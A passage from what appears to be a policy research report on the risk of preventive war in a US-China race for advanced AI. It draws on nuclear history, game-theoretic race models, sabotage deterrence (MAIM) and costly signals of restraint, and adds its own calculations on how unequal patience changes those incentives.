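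The physical damage appears to have lasted. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that nothing suggested Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But in November inspectors still could not establish the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

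Before the strikes Iran had enriched this uranium to 60 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. If enriched further, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual yardstick. Inspectors worked in Iran almost every day before June 2025, but they have lost most of their access since the strikes. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that they visited the power station at Bushehr in September 2026 but no other site. The agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to weapons.

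Iran links the return of inspectors to the war that followed their earlier reports. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. A deputy foreign minister has said that inspectors may enter the damaged sites only after the war ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met. Heavy fighting died down in April 2026, but negotiations over limits on the programme never began in earnest.

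The bombing therefore reduced both what Iran could produce and what outsiders could know about it. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how many years the strikes delayed the programme, which depends on whether Iran can recover the uranium and has a hidden place to enrich it.

### What a rival can see, and what a strike costs

The model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains much of this uneven record. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid shifts of power come from a state's own decision to arm. Models such as Fearon's take the shift as given, but if a state chooses to arm, a stronger rival can try to deter it.

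They argue that the stronger state lets the programme go ahead if it would lose less from the new weapons than from a war to prevent them. If it would lose more from the weapons, the outcome depends on how well it can observe the programme. When it can observe everything, the weaker state does not build, because it knows that a strike would follow, and peace holds. When it cannot, the weaker state may try to finish the weapons before they are detected, and the stronger state, knowing this, may strike on suspicion.

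Suppose a bomb would be worth 40 units to the weaker state, the programme costs 4, and a strike would do another 20 units of damage. If the stronger state strikes only when it has proof, the weaker state gains on average by building as long as the chance of discovery is below 60 per cent.

Now suppose the stronger state would lose 40 units if its rival got the bomb and 10 units if it launched a strike. Without proof, striking is the better choice on average once it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 25 per cent. If better aircraft cut the loss from a strike to 4 units, that threshold falls to 10 per cent, and a state that strikes at that level will usually hit a rival that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against rivals that are not arming. Their example is the American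 invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear weapons programme.

In the Soviet case the expected shift was very large, but so were the likely losses from a war, and American planners did not know where all the important plants were. In the Chinese case the likely losses were smaller, but officials also expected a smaller shift. Israel saw an Iraqi or Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence and could destroy a single reactor in one raid. Syria fits the second step of the argument best, because it tried to finish a reactor in secret and was discovered shortly before it could succeed.

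Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 fit less neatly, since inspectors in both countries could see the main declared plants but could not tell whether the government meant to build a bomb, or how soon. Visibility in the model therefore has to cover the decision to arm as well as the site where the work takes place. Iran also shows that a strike can change the conditions for the next one. If bombing drives inspectors out, a secret programme is less likely to be discovered, so building a bomb becomes more attractive and a rival has more reason to act on suspicion.

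### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bomb-makers need uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants that a rival can often find and destroy. Training a leading AI model also takes large sites, so strikes or sabotage against data centres could delay it. But a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another country in hours. An attack on State B's data centres after training might reduce the number of agents B could run, but not to zero.

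Nuclear tests can also be detected from a distance. American aircraft found radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, even though the CIA's forecast had been wrong. A state's first reliable patient agent would leave no such trace, so the leader might still believe it had a monopoly a year after losing it. The second step of Debs and Monteiro's argument would then apply more often, because some states would run secret programmes and others would suspect them.

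The risk of retaliation also differs. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. The United States and China, the two leading AI countries, both have them, so a large attack by one on the other would risk nuclear retaliation, which Israel did not face when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. For these two countries, American restraint towards the Soviet Union is a better guide than the Osirak raid. A smaller country that tried to build patient agents would have less protection from attack.

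A monopoly on patient agents might also be worth more than the atomic monopoly was. American bombs did little for the United States in ordinary negotiations and did not help it design the next bomb much faster. Patient agents could improve A's terms in hundreds of small disputes and perhaps speed up the development of their successors. A state with such a monopoly would have more to lose than the United States did when the monopoly ended, but it would also have more time to profit from it in peace.

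The people in all these governments discounted the future at ordinary rates. A patient agent would give the same expected decline more weight, so their restraint may be a poor guide to what it would advise, unless its instructions also made it count the lasting damage of a nuclear war.

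## Games built to model a race between states for advanced AI

Battleships and atomic bombs are imperfect analogies for AI agents, so some researchers have built games to model the AI race itself. In most of these games, the main danger is AI that its makers cannot control, rather than a war over a shift of power. In some, the rivals differ in capability or in what they know, but none of the games appears to give them different discount factors.

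### Safety traded for speed

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than lowering safety does.

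Suppose μ is 2 and there are two teams, each of which considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. If neither knows either team's capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A leader that knows its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and with a lead of 0.3 it accepts a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

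These figures depend on how much the teams dislike losing. If a rival's success were only half as bad as a disaster, the risk would be 19 per cent with private knowledge and 23 per cent with public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues also find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both μ and the hostility between teams are low.

### One choice between caution and speed

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, models governments instead of development teams. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

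The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff *F*, and the other gets a smaller payoff *S* from using the technology later. If both accelerate or neither does, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country lowers both payoffs by *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates improves its expected payoff, before the shared cost, by

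*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(F − S)

If *g* is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is greater, both countries can safely keep to the baseline as long as each expects the other to.

For example, if F is 100, S is 20 and *x* is 0.25, then *g* is 20. If each country would lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe, acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk when *c* is 10 and three points when *c* is 30.

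| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

In the right-hand column, each country prefers to keep to the baseline if its rival does, and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. On these payoffs, a country should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above *g*/*c*, or 67 per cent. If *c* were 200, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the two countries to agree on how large the risk is and be able to verify each other's conduct.

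Inspections could also reveal which country is ahead, and such knowledge raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that verification slows an AGI race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

Mutual acceleration remains stable in the RAND model however large *c* becomes, because a country whose rival is accelerating gains no safety by holding back. Both countries suffer the full harm once either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* obtains a similar result in a different model, where a catastrophe that harms all players equally does not affect their decisions about when to act.

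The assumption is questionable because a careful winner might avoid the catastrophe. If the loss *c* arose only when an accelerating country won, a country in the example would hold back even against a racing rival once *c* exceeded 80.

### When the race has many rounds

Ordinary repeated games fit this race poorly because the arrival of AGI ends it. In Abraham and colleagues' second model, the countries choose again in every round, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in that round. Until AGI arrives, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets H a round if both keep to the baseline and R if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets T.

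Suppose both promise to keep to the baseline and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the promise. Cooperation then lasts if

*c* + (H − R)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(T − R)

If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, this reduces to *c* > (1 − *p*)*g*. With *g* at 20 and *c* at 10, cooperation holds as long as the chance that AGI arrives in a round is below 50 per cent. The single-round game with these numbers was a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition helps because a country that cheats has a head start for only one round. After that, both countries race on equal terms and bear the shared risk.

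Interim returns can change this result considerably. With H at 4 and R at 3, cooperation would still hold up to a 48 per cent chance of AGI per round if a country that accelerated alone earned 6 in that round. If the country earned 30 instead, perhaps by capturing a large export market, the limit would fall to about 6 per cent.

As AGI becomes very unlikely in any one round, cooperation depends on whether H is greater than R. Abraham and colleagues leave the values of these returns open, so R could be greater. If H were 3 and R were 4, with a 5 per cent chance of AGI a year, the countries would expect to earn 19 more units by racing while they waited for AGI. Both would then prefer racing to restraint, even with a *c* of 10.

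### Why repetition can make the rivalry worse

In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about repetition. The paper models the United States and China in a sequence of games. The first is a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

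Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilizing weapons that AGI breakthroughs might make possible), followed by repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The last version includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals and the spread of dangerous technology. These risks can make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate to prevent that spread.

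Repetition usually supports cooperation, but sabotage or a breakthrough could leave a cheated state too weak to retaliate, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Judging from the other models, this is probably one reason for Root's result.

The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of arms agreements, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows the effect. Suppose a state that cheats has a probability *r* of crippling its rival and collecting 5 in every later round. Otherwise the rival retaliates and both get 1 from then on. Cooperation now requires δ(1 − *r*) to be at least 0.5, which is impossible if *r* is above one half, however patient the states are.

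A longer future can then increase the temptation to cheat. If *r* is 0.75, cheating yields 2 more than cooperating in a single-round game, but 11 more in a repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9. This result depends on a successful attack bringing a permanent advantage. If the victim could rebuild within a few rounds, the threat of retaliation would regain much of its deterrent effect.

### When a pause serves self-interest

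In the RAND models, both countries are equally capable, so the models don't cover a race in which one state is well ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow a gap in capability and ask when each of two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

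In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of its AI, while one that pauses and wins has no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause when

C ≥ [W/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × L − 1

Here *s* is the safety level of a racing state, normally 0.85, and L is the probability that the state would lose if both paused. A higher σ makes the result of the race depend more on luck. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equally capable states can sustain a pause if C is at least 1.6, meaning a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

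Roussel and colleagues derive a second threshold for a state whose rival is racing. The table combines both thresholds, using the same values of W and σ.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Both race if C is below | What happens in between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | both pause or both race, depending on trust | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | both pause or both race, depending on trust | 4.3 |
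| 88% | 1.4 | the leader pauses and the other races | 3.6 |

A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning can pause at little risk because it would probably still win. A C of 3.6 is then enough to make both states pause without trust, while equally matched states would need a C of 8.9. As State B catches up during the transition period, a pause that did not depend on trust could therefore come to depend on it.

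The thresholds change a good deal with the assumptions. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, C would have to be at least 2.9 rather than 1.6 for equal states to sustain a pause. Doubling σ, or reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7, would lower that threshold to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. In their formulas, however, one state always wins, even when both pause. σ therefore measures how much luck affects the race, and a state that pauses risks losing only its position. A moratorium that delayed the benefits of superintelligence for decades, or prevented them altogether, would be harder to justify on grounds of self-interest.

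They also argue that governments are raising their estimates of the cost of losing control. As evidence they cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and new government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but we can't infer from it what value of C a government would act on, because a state can found a safety institute and still fear its rival's lead more than an accident.

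Beliefs of this kind are one subject of Breakwater, a simulation of the rivalry between the United States and China. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), researchers are using the simulation to study when competitors might turn to cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how expectations about the pace of AI affect players' willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are not yet a test of the formal models.

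### What unequal patience would change

The three games with published formulas differ in what they allow to vary between the players.

| Game | Capability | Information | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | differs | differs only when each team knows just its own capability | none |
| Abraham and colleagues | same | same | no separate factor, since F is already a present value |
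| Roussel and colleagues | differs | same | none |

RAND's abstract of Root's paper mentions no difference in patience between the United States and China. The calculations below are this report's own extension of the RAND condition.

As before, State A discounts at 1 per cent a year and State B at 10 per cent. Suppose the first country to develop AGI gains 10 units a year for ever, the second gains 2, and *x* is still 0.25. Accelerating while the other holds back is then worth an extra 2 units a year on average. That stream has a present value of 202 units to A and 22 to B, so accelerating is worth about nine times as much to the more patient state.

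It can also increase the loss from a catastrophe, depending on when the harm comes. The table shows what each state would choose in a single-round game if its rival kept to the baseline.

| Expected harm if either state accelerates | Present cost to A | A's choice | Present cost to B | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units at once | 50 | accelerate | 50 | baseline |
| 3 units a year, starting at once | 303 | baseline | 33 | baseline |
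| 3 units a year, starting after 20 years | 248 | baseline | 5 | accelerate |

In the first row, the patient state wants to race because it accepts a severe but temporary crisis in return for a permanent lead. In the middle row, patience does not affect the choice, because the benefit and the harm both start immediately and last forever, so greater patience raises them in the same proportion. In the last row, the impatient state wants to race because it takes the gains now and gives little weight to losing control decades later.

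The two states race in both the first row and the last, because once one accelerates, the shared harm is unavoidable and the other does better to follow. Two states like B would hold back in the first row, as would two states like A in the last. In this version of the RAND model, a difference in patience can therefore start a race that two equally patient states could have avoided.

Repeated play can restore cooperation in some of these cases. If interim returns are equal and each state discounts later rounds by δ, the condition for cooperation becomes

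*c* > (1 − *p*δ)*g*

If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, *p*δ is 0.79 for A and 0.73 for B, so both states have a fairly short shadow of the future. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, the figures are 0.97 and 0.89. Patience affects the value of continued cooperation most when AGI seems far away. When AGI seems near, it matters mainly by changing how a state values the prize and the harm.

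With a 20 per cent yearly chance of AGI, A would keep an agreement in the first row of the table, because the cost there, 50, exceeds the required 42. This assumes that B discovers cheating within a year. If A could hide its acceleration for two years, the required cost would rise to about 75 and A would cheat. Such a delay is plausible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, assumes that rivals observe a company's internal capabilities only after a lag.

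In the last row, B would still cheat, because its cost is 4.9 and the condition requires 6.0. B would keep the agreement if the yearly chance of AGI were 10 per cent. A could also pay B about 0.3 units for each year inspectors confirmed that B had kept to the baseline, as in the earlier arms agreement example.

Unequal patience would also affect the moratorium model if a pause delayed the benefits of superintelligence. Suppose two equally capable states consider a ten-year pause, and a state that breaks it could immediately win or cause a catastrophe. The threshold for keeping to the pause rises from 1.6 to 2.0 for A, the more patient state, and to 4.1 for B. To keep to the pause, B would therefore need to expect a catastrophe about twice as bad as A would. With a two-year pause, the thresholds are 1.7 for A and 2.3 for B.

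## Two proposals for the transition: threatening sabotage and promising restraint

Researchers have made two main kinds of proposal for avoiding war during the transition period. In the first, states threaten to disable any AI project that could let a rival dominate them. In the second, the leading state promises not to dominate anyone and tries to make that promise believable. Neither proposal includes a discount factor, so the calculations about patience below are inferences that extend the gas field example.

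Under Fearon's 1995 condition, B attacks if A's chance of winning a war will rise by a large enough amount. We can compare the proposals by how they reduce this danger. A proposal can lower A's future chance of winning, raise A's present chance or the cost of war, or give A a way to promise not to use all the strength it gains.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack the other without ruinous retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect a rival to disable the project before it is complete. Rivals have reason to do so because the state could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone,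 or keep control and use it to dominate them.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and needs no treaty, as long as governments recognise it. They describe a ladder of responses that rises from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They prefer MAIM to a voluntary pause, which they think states could not verify and would cheat on. They also reject a national crash programme to win a monopoly, arguing that satellites would spot the site and China would not wait quietly for the result.

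The proposal assumes that rivals can recognise a dangerous project in time and can stop it without starting a larger war.

For the first, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage, and later on inspections that states would accept in order to avoid sabotage. They suggest that an AI system might one day inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether the rival had broken the rules, without revealing secrets. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify an attack. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and no single step would look like a bid for dominance. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and either could mistake ordinary progress for the decisive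 moment.

A treaty could set the threshold for an attack in advance. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) permits "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Other members would not obstruct a reasonable action, but they would review it afterwards for abuse. Similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated, but this draft makes them explicit so that governments understand the incentives, even if they wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. Written rules would reduce disputes about what justifies an attack, but someone would still have to detect the violation.

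Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the largest data centres, which a rival could attack to stop a project, are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could interfere during construction. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough, but Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

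To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of threat, build data centres far from cities and improve their options for acting without physical force. They want rivals to distinguish projects that could upset the balance of power from data centres that only run consumer services. They also regard the stand-off as temporary, because states that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspections and end it.

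Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first, whereas mutual assured destruction during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. MAIM may also encourage a state to hurry toward superintelligence, because reaching it before an attack might let the state prevent the attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formal reason why a Cold War kind of deterrence might fail in an AI race. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π, costs I in any case, and brings retaliation that costs D if it fails. A state gains from striking only if victory is worth more than

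(I + (1 − π)D)/π

With π at 0.9 and I at 10, victory must be worth at least 122 if the loss from retaliation is 1,000, and at least 1,122 if the loss is 10,000. The fear of retaliation therefore restrains the state. In the paper's AI race, the winner dominates its rivals completely, so it has no retaliation to fear. MAIM is meant to solve this problem by punishing the leader before it wins.

### Sabotage, delay and patience

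If the threat of sabotage works, A never gains the extra strength, so its future chance of winning stays low. But when sabotage is easy to carry out and deny, a state has less to lose by acting, and both Abbink and colleagues' experiment and Debs and Monteiro's model suggest that this makes an attack more tempting.

Sabotage may also just delay a project, in which case patience affects the two states very differently. In the original gas field example, A's agents would let it demand 80 units a year instead of 50 from the fifth year on. Suppose the project costs A 150 units, which it loses if B's sabotage succeeds. The table shows what each outcome is worth today at the two discount rates used throughout.

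| Quantity | At 1 per cent a year | At 10 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value to B of delaying the shift by two years | 57 units | 36 units |
| Value to B of preventing the shift for ever | 2,883 units | 205 units |
| Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter A | 95% | 27% |

Patience raises the value of a two-year delay by little more than half, so sabotage that only gains time would tempt a patient B slightly more than an impatient one. Permanent prevention is worth fourteen times as much to a patient B as to an impatient one, so a patient B would accept much larger risks for an attack that ended the danger, such as a war that destroyed A's ability to rebuild.

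The last row is more troubling for MAIM. An impatient A would abandon the project if it thought sabotage had more than a 27 per cent chance of success, whereas a patient A would continue unless it was almost certain to fail, because it values even a small chance of a permanent gain so highly. This assumes that sabotage ends the project. If A could start again two years later, B would find A even harder to deter.

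The threat also applies only to the training of more capable models, because A could make an existing model patient by giving it a one-sentence instruction, which no rival could disable.

### How likely is an attack on an AI programme?

The case for either proposal depends partly on how likely preventive attacks would be without it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but they think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

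That conclusion fits the earlier inference that the end of the transition, when A expects to lose its lead, is more dangerous than the beginning. Burdette and Demelash reach it from the political effects of AGI rather than from unequal patience. Their result also suggests a weakness in MAIM, which focuses on the state that is behind. The leader may have a stronger motive to attack and, because of its AI, better means of doing so.

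Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon wrote about AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI would not end nuclear-armed states' vulnerability to one another. To escape it, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

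A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon therefore cannot see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The rival could also respond by hiding or moving its weapons, finding other ways to deliver them, and using decoys. Even a brilliant design for a new weapon would have to be funded and built, which would require thousands of decisions by people with different interests and give the other side time to react.

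Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, A could not conquer a nuclear-armed B even if A's economy grew enormously.

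In terms of Fearon's condition, his argument implies that A's future chance of conquering B stays close to its present chance and that the cost of war is very large. The argument applies more strongly to B's survival than to its half of the gas field. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, in some cases even from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cares about it. A power shift could therefore still worsen B's position in smaller disputes.

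Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to use force in a crisis. They also object to what they take to be his reason for discounting superintelligence, which is that nobody can define something humans cannot yet conceive of. They note that viruses were once hard to conceive of too, and biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. This second reply weakens Fearon's remarks about definitions more than his main argument, which relies on the limits of testing and information and which he intends to cover superintelligence.

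The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that a preventive attack requires both a motive and a decision that attacking is worth the risk. That decision depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what AGI can really do. Mueller adds that a threat of punishment works poorly against covert attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues would have states use first, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

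Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is now racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports. If they are right, China may feel less threatened by an American lead than MAIM assumes. But the belief that a race is under way could start one. They also think AI rivalry could turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war without any attack on a data centre.

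### Promising not to use an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the leader could reassure its rivals. They define restraint as the United States not threatening the survival of other countries, even if its AI made that easy. They present this as being in America's own interest, because a preventive war with a major power would be very damaging even if America won. They leave open whether restraint is better than other ways of keeping the peace.

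Supporters of MAIM answer that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, a claim Patell and Guest attribute to a 2025 article by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building such trust deliberately. They agree that doing so would be very hard if B were certain that A would gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it. But B may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that A will get it, or that A would use it. A modest increase in B's trust in A might then be enough to prevent war.

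Promising restraint changes a part of Fearon's condition that MAIM does not. A still becomes stronger, but B no longer expects A to take everything its strength allows. However, the promise covers only B's survival, so A could keep it and still use its stronger position to reduce B's share of the gas field from 50 units to 20. B would therefore keep some motive for preventive war, though a much weaker one.

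Two problems make A's promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large to A today may seem trivial once AI has made A far richer and stronger. The second is the type shift problem. B may trust A's present leaders but fear their successors, or fear that the same leaders will change once A is close to dominance.

A state can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action whose cost makes the state's words more believable. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds.

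| Signal | When A pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, only if it breaks its word | a public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | later, whatever it does | maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | now, but A recovers it by keeping its word | assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs and instalment costs would not reassure B, because an aggressive A would be at least as willing to bear them as a restrained A. An aggressive A has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since peace gives it time to become dominant. It would therefore copy any signal that a restrained A would be willing to send.

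Patience makes that imitation more attractive. If A could take B's 50 units a year forever, starting in ten years, that would be worth 4,572 units today to a patient aggressor and 212 to an impatient one. The patient aggressor would therefore give up far more to appear harmless in the meantime.

### A promise with a penalty

Patell and Guest's appendix contains a simple model of tying hands. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first makes a promise that carries a penalty *m* for breaking it. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would stop A but reduce each side's payoff by *c*. If B holds back, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it would reduce B's payoff by V_B, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A would gain V_D from using it, and a restrained A would gain nothing.

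The promise keeps the peace if

V_D ≤ *m*

An aggressive A then gains nothing by breaking its promise, so B has no reason to attack. B still does not know which kind of state A is, because both kinds make the same promise and keep it to avoid the penalty.

The promise reveals A's intentions in only one case. An aggressive A may fear that B will catch up if A leaves its advantage unused. If A would rather fight a war now than take that risk, and the penalty is large enough, it will refuse to make the promise. B then learns that A is aggressive, but the refusal leads straight to war.

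Patience changes how much A values the gain from breaking the promise and how much the penalty matters to it. Suppose A has already gained its advantage and could take B's 50 units a year for ever. The gain is then worth 5,050 units to A if it discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, and 550 if it discounts at 10 per cent.

| Penalty for breaking the promise | Cost to a patient A | Does it hold? | Cost to an impatient A | Does it hold? |
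|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units at once | 1,000 | no | 1,000 | yes |
| 60 units a year for ever, starting at once | 6,060 | yes | 660 | yes |
| 60 units a year for ever, starting after ten years | 5,486 | yes | 254 | no |

A single large penalty, such as the loss of some assets, restrains an impatient state but not a patient one. A slow, permanent penalty, such as the loss of trade and allies, restrains only a patient state. A patient agent therefore makes A's promise more believable only if the penalty lasts about as long as the gain.

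Lasting penalties are the hardest to guarantee in this setting, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need the partners who would impose them. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. A would still have some reason to avoid damage to its reputation, since it might do better by growing rich among willing partners than by ruling hostile ones, but Patell and Guest think this is probably not enough by itself to deter A from breaking its promise.

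The appendix also covers changes in A's intentions. If *p* is the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive and uses its advantage, B holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/V_B

Suppose B would lose 100 units now by fighting a preventive war, or 50 units a year, starting in ten years, if A came to dominate it. The later loss is worth 212 units today if B is impatient and 4,572 if it is patient. An impatient B would accept up to a 47 per cent chance of betrayal rather than go to war, while a patient B would accept only about 2 per cent. A patient adviser in B's government could thus undo much of the reassurance A had offered.

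Lasting war damage would bring the two closer together. If B would lose 40 units a year for ever after a war, an impatient B would never attack, and a patient B would tolerate an 88 per cent chance of betrayal. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive, and this is one way it would support a policy of restraint.

Patell and Guest treat the second condition as a separate threat to the promise, but it matters only if A's new leaders value dominance more than avoiding the penalty. In the model, a penalty large enough to keep an aggressive government to the promise would also work on one that became aggressive later, so it solves both problems. In practice, B would have to guess how much a future government of A might want dominance.

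### Making the promise harder to break

Assets held in escrow by an independent third party could provide a more reliable penalty than reputation. A would get them back only if it kept its promise. Patell and Guest's most practical version involves AI chips, which A could keep in another country and use remotely. If A attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. A might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

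If A recovered its assets after ten years, it could wait and then attack. The wait would reduce the value of domination by less than 10 per cent for a patient A, but by more than 60 per cent for an impatient one. A temporary arrangement could still work if B used the time to build comparable agents, because A would then lose its advantage before the penalty expired.

Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for A to attack even if its leaders wanted to. A could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against other countries. It could write respect for sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. More speculatively, it could build weapons that work only after an enemy attack or that cannot operate inside a rival's territory.

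These guarantees face serious technical problems. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. B would have to check A's known models and be sure that A had no secret ones. Ordinary scientific research by a peaceful model might still produce new weapons, and a model that respected sovereignty might help build a successor without that restraint.

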